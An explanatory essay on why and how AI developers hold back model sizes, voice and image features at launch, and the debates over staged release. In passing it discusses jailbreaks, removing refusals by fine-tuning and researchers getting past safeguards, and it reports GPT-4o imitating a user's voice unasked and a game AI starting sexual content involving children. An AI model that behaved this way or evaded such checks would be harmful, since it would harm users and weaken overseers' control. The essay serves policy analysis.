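# Withholding model sizes, modalities and features when AI systems are launched

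## What developers hold back at launch and how they enforce it

Companies often deliberately hold back part of an AI system at launch, such as a larger version of the model, the ability to speak or see, or a function they expect some people to misuse. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement of 13 May, described a single neural network that takes in any mixture of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. That day, however, customers could send the model only text and images, and it answered only in text.

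OpenAI initially withheld GPT-4o's ability to process and produce sound directly, which allowed the model to pick up a tone of voice or laugh. ChatGPT could already hold spoken conversations, but it used three separate models to turn speech into text, write a reply and read the reply aloud. OpenAI also said that when it released GPT-4o's speech, it would offer only preset voices, which are synthetic voices the company makes in advance and approves.

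### Four things a developer can withhold

Here, "limit" means any of four things a developer withholds at launch: a larger model, a modality, a feature or a class of output.

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are adjustable numbers whose values are set in training. Those values are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Developers often train one design at several sizes, which lets them publish a small model and withhold a larger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator whose four versions ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

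A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. GPT-4o's speech was a withheld modality.

A feature is narrower than a modality. It is one particular use of inputs and outputs that the system already handles. Voice cloning, for example, means generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. It requires only the ability to take in recordings and produce speech, and GPT-4o does both. OpenAI chose not to offer voice cloning, although the model is capable of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a published report on the system's risks, tests and safeguards, describes rare cases in testing where the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

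A developer can also release a feature but withhold some kinds of output. An image generator may draw people but not recognisable real people. The first customers to try GPT-4o's speech got a version that OpenAI had instructed not to sing.

These kinds of withholding overlap. Offering only preset voices, for example, could be described as withholding a feature (voice cloning) or as forbidding a class of output (every voice but a few). The kinds still differ in how they affect customers and how they are enforced. Withholding a whole modality requires no detection, but it deprives every customer, including the great majority with harmless purposes. Withholding a class of output affects most customers little, but the developer needs a way to recognise each forbidden output when it is produced.

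### Where a limit sits

The most direct method is to keep the weights private. The developer can lift this restriction by publishing them, but other people can also defeat it through leaks or theft. Solaiman (2023) recorded a leak in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a version on its own servers before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

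Nobody can restore this limit after release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that it could not add safeguards to the two models or revoke access after release. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still release it in stages. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues present this as an example of careful release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.AI co-wrote.

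If the weights stay private, customers reach the model through an app or an API, which lets outside software use the model on the developer's servers. The developer decides what the app or API accepts and returns. If customers can't upload a sample of someone's voice, they can't clone it there, even if the model is capable of doing so. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide lists 13 built-in voices. The developer can turn such a limit on or off within hours, and can also do so by accident. In June 2024, OpenAI mistakenly gave a few users access to GPT-4o's unreleased voice, and one of them recorded it telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) shares the recording and notes that OpenAI confirmed the mistake.

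A third way to enforce limits is to train the model itself, after the main phase of training, to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices but still to attribute famous quotations. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln when asked who is saying "four score and seven years ago", but decline to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. In OpenAI's tests, the share of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%, which still left about one permitted question in six without a correct answer.

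Users can sometimes get round this training with a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests to evade a safeguard. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusals more easily, through a small amount of further training on harmful examples. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes do the same to a model on the developer's servers if the developer sells them a way to adapt it. A developer can repair a model it hosts, but if it has published the model, it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. Removing dangerous material before training lasts better because the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added later. Even then, a user can supply the missing information along with the question.

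A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. OpenAI built one for GPT-4o's speech that compares the voice with the chosen preset as the audio is generated, and ends the conversation if they do not match. OpenAI reported that it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, and that about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

Anthropic used classifiers more ambitiously for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. At the launch on 9 June 2026, it said that classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. These requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer can loosen or tighten classifiers on its own servers at any time, and can switch them off for chosen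 customers. However, users may get past them with jailbreaks, and if a model's weights are published, anyone running it can leave the classifiers out.

Terms of use forbid certain uses but do not technically prevent them, so users can ignore them. The developer enforces them afterwards by closing an account or going to court. The developer can change its terms for a hosted system at any time, but Solaiman notes that licences are hard to enforce on downloaded models, because nobody can fully monitor how people use them, and that lawsuits take time and money. The restrictions also tend to get lost when people upload altered copies.

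Finally, a developer can give a withheld ability only to vetted people or organisations, an approach called trusted access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Approved users can undermine the vetting by sharing a password, a screen or, if they hold one, a copy of the weights. The developer can revoke access to a hosted model but cannot retrieve a copy. Vetting also depends on what the developer can check. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

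Most launches combine several of these methods. OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices through the options in the product, training and a classifier, so a user who got past the training still faced the classifier. Publishing a model's weights removes most of these restrictions, leaving the training and the licence, which are the easiest for a determined user to defeat.

### How to measure how long a limit lasts

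To compare how long limits last, each must be measured between the same two events: the first public announcement of the ability and general availability, when any ordinary customer can use it. Access for partners and testers is dated separately.

The length of the delay for GPT-4o's speech depends on which dates are used. Outside testers had access from early March 2024, and OpenAI announced the feature on 13 May. On 8 August it was still in what the company called a limited alpha. By 28 October Willison (2024), in *Prompt GPT-4o audio*, had published a small tool that produced the model's speech through OpenAI's API. Programmers therefore waited at most 168 days from the announcement, or nearly eight months from the testers' first access. Counting from the announcement to the accidental release in June gives about six weeks. If an app and an API open on different days, each needs its own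 figure.

The announcement is the better starting point for measuring a delay because outsiders can verify it, and because potential imitators and misusers know from that day that the ability exists. But a developer that tests in secret for half a year before announcing will appear to have delayed less than one that announces early, even if both waited equally long. Outsiders also cannot see when a secret limit begins. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with an undisclosed restriction on its use for AI research, then dropped the policy by the next day after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Goldman (2026) reported the reversal in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

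General availability is also a modest standard. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, meaning what a developer makes available and to whom, from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable the system is. The measured delay ends when a model goes on sale to everyone, even though many people may be unable to afford it.

### How limits end, and why the stated reason is not enough

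A limit can have five outcomes:

- The developer lifts it, and any customer can use the ability with no special safeguard in its place.
- A narrower safeguard replaces it. The ability becomes generally available, while classifiers or refusals still block the uses that worry the developer most.
- The developer opens the ability to vetted users only.
- The developer keeps the limit. In OpenAI's *Introducing our next generation audio models*, for example, the company again restricted its speech models to preset voices.
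- The product closes, and the limit ends with it. Nobody then finds out how long the limit would have lasted.

Each limit has its own outcome, so one launch can produce several. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced in a single notice that Fable 5 was generally available and that Mythos 5 was available to a small group of customers.

Developers usually explain why they lift a limit. Their explanations are worth considering, but several things tend to change at once, and the company has an interest in how its decision looks. When OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's speech, it said it still had work to do on technical infrastructure, usability and safety. A shortage of servers would have caused the same delay as an unfinished classifier, and readers can't tell from the announcement which kind of work held up the release. When OpenAI lifted its limits on GPT-2, it cited a lack of evidence of misuse,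 but outsiders had already built similar models by then.

A condition that the developer publishes in advance is more informative. In April 2026 Anthropic said it hoped to release abilities like those of Mythos to all users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and in June it declared its safeguards robust enough. Outside testers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole range of forbidden behaviour, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. But the condition set no numerical threshold, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it. The tests also cannot show that the company would have waited longer if the safeguards had been worse. It would help to know what else happened around the same date, such as a rival's launch of the same ability, and whether developers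 without the new safeguard lifted their limits anyway.

The cause of the June 2026 suspension is unusually clear. Anthropic disabled the models to comply with a US government order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It also argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government then lifted its order, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the classifier or the argument persuaded officials.

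## The case for releasing a reduced system first

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training code and training text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to generate misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. Trolls with fake accounts and simple bots were already attacking people online, and OpenAI worried that fluent text on demand would make fakes cheaper and easier to tailor. With some further training on Amazon reviews, for example, GPT-2 could write a review to match a chosen star rating.

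On familiar subjects, the model produced reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give AI researchers time to debate what they should publish, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long done. An outside defence in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, added that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

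### Using the time between releases

In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It described staged release that May, in an update to its February announcement. Under this approach, a developer publishes a family of models gradually, so that people can study each one and the developer can see what happens before publishing the next. OpenAI then released a model about three times the size of the first, and shared two still larger models with partners in AI and security.

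Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues developed this reasoning in their 2019 report on GPT-2. A small model resembles the larger versions, so some of their biases and misuses should appear in it while the risk is lower. OpenAI judged the second model it released riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model.

The pause also gives other people time to prepare. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists research by several partners: the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether the model's text could still be detected after someone retrained it on a specialised subject. OpenAI also published large samples of text from all four sizes, including the two it was withholding, so researchers could start building detectors for a model they did not have.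 OpenAI thought ordinary readers would need to become more sceptical of online text, as they were already learning to be with images.

OpenAI decided when to release the next model size by considering how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others would copy it, what misuse was known and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It did not say what level of any of these would stop a release.

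### Learning from use

With GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, OpenAI restricted access instead of size. From June 2020 it offered the model through an API, at first to a small group. In a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI quoted its original reasoning that nobody could predict how people would use the model, so it was safer to broaden access over time through an API it could still adjust.

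OpenAI came to call this approach iterative deployment. A developer launches with strict limits, learns from what users do, and relaxes them as it gains confidence. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how OpenAI reviewed customers' intended uses, capped how much text they could generate, and tried out riskier uses with a few customers first. The company eventually dropped its waiting list, saying it had become better at detecting and responding to misuse.

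One of those trials is good evidence for the approach. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. It also stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

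OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. The company had a commercial reason to reach this conclusion, because it was selling access to the model, but the example of the length limits is specific and doesn't make the company look especially good. The example also weakens the 2019 argument, which relied on OpenAI's ability to predict which misuses to fear.

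By March 2025, OpenAI was applying the idea to whole generations of AI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it argued that AI improves gradually and that learning from the current system is the way to make the next one safe. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all intellectual work, would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported him as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a leap.

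The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it feared spam and fake news, and in its May update it described learning from each stage. But the two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Staged release gives the public less than the developer has until evidence has been gathered, while iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in 2025, may give the public the newest system immediately and use the evidence to make the next one safer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful abilities before developers had fully dealt with them.

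### A scale from closed to open

In 2023 Solaiman, who had led the 2019 report, proposed a scale of six levels of access. The first is fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, which outsiders could not use at all. The second is gradual or staged release, such as that of GPT-2. The third is hosted systems, such as the image generator Midjourney, which people can use only through a web page or app. The fourth is API access, which lets researchers probe a model more thoroughly. The fifth is downloadable models, which come with their weights, and the sixth is fully open models, such as BLOOM, which also come with their training data and other components. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control.

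Staged release moves a system along this scale, so it is hard to place at any one level. For instance, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and added an API seven months later. A developer can stop at any level, so it has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

Solaiman also argued that specialists in fields such as disinformation and medicine should start work while systems are still weak. Research had found that GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2 of producing extremist text. Researchers who begin with the weaker model can have their methods ready for the stronger one, even if the weaker model's results understate the danger.

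### A head start for defenders

A more recent version of the argument puts less weight on testing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, rejected the hope of keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She recommended using "adaptation buffers" instead. *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview by the Cognitive Revolution, defines these as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society can build up its defences during that time.

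A developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying general availability, and make it more useful by giving defenders the withheld system early. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos in 2026, under the name Project Glasswing. The argument is stronger when a defence lasts. Once programmers have fixed a software flaw, an attacker who gets the model later can't exploit it on computers that have installed the fix. The argument is weaker for a detector of machine-written text, which may stop working when the next model comes out.

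The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related case for resilience, because many separate defences can survive the failure of any one, whereas restricting access depends on a single chokepoint. On this view, a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to build those defences.

### What each version depends on

The arguments rest on four assumptions, though not every version needs all of them.

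| | Others cannot soon copy the ability | People use the time | The reduced system is a guide to the full one | The developer would keep the limit after bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a smaller model first | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Iterative deployment | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Head start for defenders | Needed | Needed | Not if defenders get the full system | Not if the defences are ready in time |

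Copying matters less to iterative deployment because a developer can make its own product safer even while rivals sell the same ability. For the other two versions, it matters who can copy the model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models pointed out that a group able to run a large disinformation or hacking campaign could probably build a similar model itself. A limit mainly stops people who could use a model but not make one, such as spammers, writers of fake reviews and students who want to cheat. But it stops them only until one capable group publishes a copy. The copies of GPT-2 removed much of the protection that delay offered, even though OpenAI's partners were using the time.

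Even if nobody copies the model, the time can go to waste. Solaiman noted that stages have no standard length, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A pause of a few weeks would end before most academics had designed a study.

The least secure assumption is that a reduced system is a good guide to the full one. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) defines staged release as publishing larger models only if nobody observes meaningful misuse of the smaller one. A model could easily pass that test because it is too weak to be worth misusing, or too awkward or expensive to run. *Beyond Release* estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more, and warns that a simple interface opens a model to malicious people with few computer skills. A developer that tests a model on programmers and then puts it in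 a free app has therefore changed who can misuse it, even if the model is the same.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from earlier ones. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

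Finally, someone must be willing to act on bad findings. In its six-month update on GPT-2, OpenAI said that its partners' research would influence its later decisions, but it already planned to publish the full model within a few months. Brundage's deeper worry in 2025 was that OpenAI was coming to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. If so, a trial that found moderate or uncertain risks would change nothing. Developers have even less reason to act once rivals have copied what was withheld, because keeping the limit then loses sales without protecting many people. Even a developer with no rivals can ignore bad findings if it has a launch date to meet.

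### A neutral board

The Stanford centre was trying to solve a different problem, the developer's control over who tests the withheld system. OpenAI had given a few news outlets a limited demonstration of GPT-2, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the centre warned that developers who choose their own testers invite accusations of favouritism and of manipulating how the public sees their product. Testers may also fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

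The centre proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should decide who gets early access. The board would pick people from many disciplines and parts of society, who would have less reason to please the developer. This should produce better evidence, but the board would not decide whether the next stage goes ahead, so a developer could still launch after a damning audit.

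*How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that a company's ethics board could oversee individual releases. Its influence would depend on its members' expertise and resources, and on whether its decisions bind the company. Governments could make such decisions binding, but an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that if officials review models under unknown standards, approval may depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on safety. The article added that reviewing public releases does not address the risks of systems that companies use internally.

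### What advocates concede

Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, is among its frankest critics. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better models, much later than he had expected and so far with milder effects. He thought OpenAI had asked what an organisation as skilled as itself might do with GPT-2, when few such organisations exist. Misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its list. For example, it had compared machine-written news with real news but had not tested impersonation.

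Clark suspected that the slow release had even encouraged copying, because other researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is a guess, since nobody can know how many copies would have appeared if OpenAI had published everything at once. His argument about cost is firmer. By his rough and deliberately cautious estimates, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, so no developer can keep such an ability scarce for long. But OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would gain some time, and a 200-fold fall in cost over five years does not rule out a useful delay of a few months.

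Solaiman conceded that when a company restricts access, it also decides who may study and benefit from its system, which adds to the power of firms that already control most of the computing resources and data. Better forecasts would not fix this problem. Language models had become more closed since GPT-2, especially the powerful ones from large companies.

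## The objections: that limits are futile, unfair to users or too short-lived

Critics of withholding disagree with one another. Some think limits don't stop dangerous people, and others think they mostly stop people with good reasons to use the system. A third group wants limits that are stricter and harder to remove. A developer can't satisfy all three groups, because dropping a limit when users complain confirms the third group's suspicion that the developer was never going to keep it.

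### That withholding is futile

Academic researchers who worked on language mostly disliked GPT-2's partial release. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt. It did attract media attention, and Zachary Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, cited a headline in which the Guardian told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse".

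Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, made the more serious argument that OpenAI's paper and blog post already gave capable people enough to reproduce the model. Withholding it would therefore do little to stop malicious copying, but would deprive students and academics with few resources. Both claims hold if copying is expensive, but then the limit also shuts out spammers with little money. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how many people are in each group and what they would have done with the model.

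In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies such as chemical weapons, which do physical harm, from deceptive ones, which work on people's minds. He argued that society has to restrict access to the first kind, though keeping the details secret only delays their rediscovery by months or years. Publicity is the better defence against the second kind, because a trick loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin's retouchers could deceive viewers by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Thirty years after Photoshop, everyone knows they can be, and society has come through fairly well.

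Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse. The unicorns in OpenAI's showcase sample, a news story about their discovery, seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He warned that nobody could check developers' claims if they stopped publishing their models.

Yet Zhang accepted a short delay even for some deceptive technologies, so that the public could take in the news before a quick attacker could act. He also asked OpenAI to commit to a date. This was close to the staged release OpenAI adopted three months later, but OpenAI wanted to keep the timing open so that it could respond to what it learned, while Zhang wanted an assurance that the delay would end.

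The Photoshop comparison works best for propaganda. Even there, knowing that some text is fake doesn't tell a reader which text, and a reader who distrusts everything will also reject what is true. Other misuse does harm without deceiving anyone. A thousand abusive messages hurt someone who knows that a machine wrote them, and a sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Public knowledge that an AI can find software flaws also protects nobody until someone fixes the flaws. Many of the abilities that developers have withheld since 2019 enable these other kinds of misuse, so Zhang's argument applies less widely than it did.

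People who tried to copy GPT-2 had to decide for themselves whether to publish. On 6 June 2019 (the date given in Leahy's 2019 list of posts), Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, posted an essay saying he would release his version on 1 July unless someone talked him out of it. He thought that exposure to the technology might push people to deal with misinformation online. A week later he changed his mind, and he explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019). An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him, but a talk with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. The argument that persuaded him had little to do with GPT-2. It was that somebody will someday build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers need to be used to delaying a release without ridicule or damage to their careers. If they rush to undo each other's caution, the argument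 went, precautions will get weaker everywhere.

He gave up little by his gesture, since his copy had turned out much weaker than the original. But the argument doesn't depend on that. It answers the objection that limits are futile, because a limit that protects nobody today could still be worth respecting as practice.

That August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *OpenGPT-2* and published their copy. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could do it, many others could too. They also argued that a public copy would help defenders, because large language models were the best tools for countering machine-written text. The first argument is persuasive about determined students but less so about spammers, who couldn't have counted on the computing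 time that Google gave both Leahy and the Brown University team.

On the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said at the time that they were not highly confident that people would use GPT-2 more for good than for harm, though a company can fear misuse and still welcome publicity. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the data science site KDnuggets, also defended OpenAI's candour, noting that the company had said how many attempts each impressive sample took, which few papers did.

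When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. So in those last months the limit served largely as a demonstration, which doesn't quite fit either Chollet's description or the ordinary sense of "safety measure".

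### That limits deny people useful tools

Askell and Brundage had put the burden of proof on the benefits, so OpenAI would hold the model back unless it was fairly sure that good uses would outweigh bad ones. Six years later, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, argued for the opposite burden of proof in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang published it in March, the week the company launched GPT-4o's image generation with looser rules.

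Jang argues first that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create, because they can't foresee what people will want. After every launch, OpenAI discovered uses that nobody there had imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. Its trial of longer GPT-3 answers had shown that it could misjudge harms as well as uses.

Her second premise is that people weigh the two sides unequally. Anyone can picture an offensive meme, and a broad ban always feels safest, so staff caught themselves asking whether the world really needed better memes. Jang thought this question unfair because it requires people to justify small, everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case, while nobody defends the jokes, ideas and friendships that a ban prevents, because they never exist. People do sometimes object to limits. Blind people complained when OpenAI limited what GPT-4 would tell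 them about faces, though they already knew what they were missing.

The argument is strongest where a refusal protects nobody in particular. OpenAI's earlier image tools had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was somehow offensive. A complete ban on swastikas would get in the way of history lessons. Willison (2025), who was writing from outside the company, welcomed the change. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as if San Francisco's values "were being pushed on the entire world", though the growing number of developers had since ended that dominance. Competition also weakens the complaint, because a user refused by one company can go to another.

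The argument is much weaker when the picture shows a real person, because the user gets the benefit and somebody else bears the harm. In Jang's own example, making "this person" heavier is harmless if the user is the person in the photograph, but may be bullying if the user is a classmate.

OpenAI did not want to judge who was important enough to count as a public figure, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models can depict. OpenAI's staff still chose the default, which treats a person who has never heard of the list like one who has agreed to appear. To use the list, people have to know that the generator exists and can depict them, and then repeat the request to every other company that sells one. A film star has an agent to do this, but a shop assistant whose former partner has kept her photographs does not. One of Jang's readers asked in the comments about opt-outs for ordinary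 people.

The opt-out list may also give powerful people too much protection. Jang mentioned satire as one reason public figures are a difficult case, yet a politician can opt out to avoid being caricatured.

Jang did not apply her principle to people under 18. OpenAI chose stronger protection whenever a decision involved them. She therefore accepts that staff should sometimes decide, at least when the people at risk can't be expected to look after themselves. A critic can fairly ask why the same reasoning doesn't cover adults who don't know about the risk.

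One possible answer to Jang is to set limits according to who bears the harm, allowing nearly anything about invented people but requiring permission for real ones. This would preserve most of the creative freedom she cares about, but someone would still have to decide what counts as satire or news, which brings back the arbiter she wanted to remove. Permission for one use also does not cover every other use. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool* (2025), complained that women who had agreed to let others use their likeness in OpenAI's video app became the subjects of fetish videos.

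### That limits are too weak

Jang expected readers to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and replied that updating policies in response to feedback is the point of iterative deployment. The third group of critics asks who checks the feedback. The developer currently sets the limit, decides when to lift it, and earns money from lifting it.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, gave an example in a New York Times essay of October 2025, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. In 2021 his team found that a customer's role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, was turning into sexual fantasies, some of them about children, and that the AI had sometimes started them. OpenAI banned erotic uses, mainly because it worried about users' emotional attachment to chatbots and lacked the tools to manage it. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that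 the company had mitigated the mental health problems among ChatGPT's users and would allow erotica for verified adults.

Adler objected that Altman had offered little evidence, but he didn't argue that the ban should last forever. OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, but none for earlier periods, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anything had improved. Adler asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* went further and called for laws, arguing that competition was pushing companies to sacrifice safety.

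Public Citizen made a similar charge that November, accusing OpenAI of rushing to be first and asking forgiveness afterwards. It demanded that the company withdraw its video generator, Sora 2. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from families' estates and an actors' union.

Two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". A newsletter essay, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out their reasoning. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing firms that supply the money won't tolerate promises that reduce returns. So even a company that began with good intentions must behave much like one that wants only profit.

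The most systematic evidence concerns safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these documents from seven companies. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Someone who read only the companies' own accounts of their revisions would have missed 64% of the changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient one that gave credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Under the strict standard, companies left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu coded the changes with several language models but no second human coder, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

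Product limits differ from these documents in that a company lifting a limit is usually launching something and wants everyone to know. But the condition it once set for lifting the limit can disappear unnoticed. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold by a concrete comparison, such as a doubling of the pace of research relative to 2020–2024. It later replaced this with "historical rates", while telling readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

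The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near a danger threshold. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers were already well known for warning about advanced AI.

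In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) objected on principle, using the political theory standard of non-domination, which holds that nobody should have power over others that those others cannot challenge. Rost argued in April 2026 that no institution could compel a laboratory to delay or withdraw a release. Two months later, the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5, so a state evidently can. But when a government acts on its own security concerns, the people a release may harm, such as a woman depicted in a fake video, still have no say over the next launch.

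One good reply from developers is that a limit nobody can change would preserve mistakes. Under Zhu's method, dropping a rule like OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's answers would count as a weakening, even if the cap had achieved little. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, but accepted that a change can also reflect learning. Zhu drew no conclusion about motives either. A high share of weakenings is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, which is all Adler wanted.

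The second reply is that companies do sometimes give up revenue. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of behaving like any other competitor, including by quietly changing its safety promises, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company. The most striking, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was holding Mythos back for four months for safety. That is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial interests always prevail. But the account comes from Amodei, whose own conduct was in question, and Anthropic had a lead over rivals during those four months, so the delay doesn't show what the company would do after a year without a lead.

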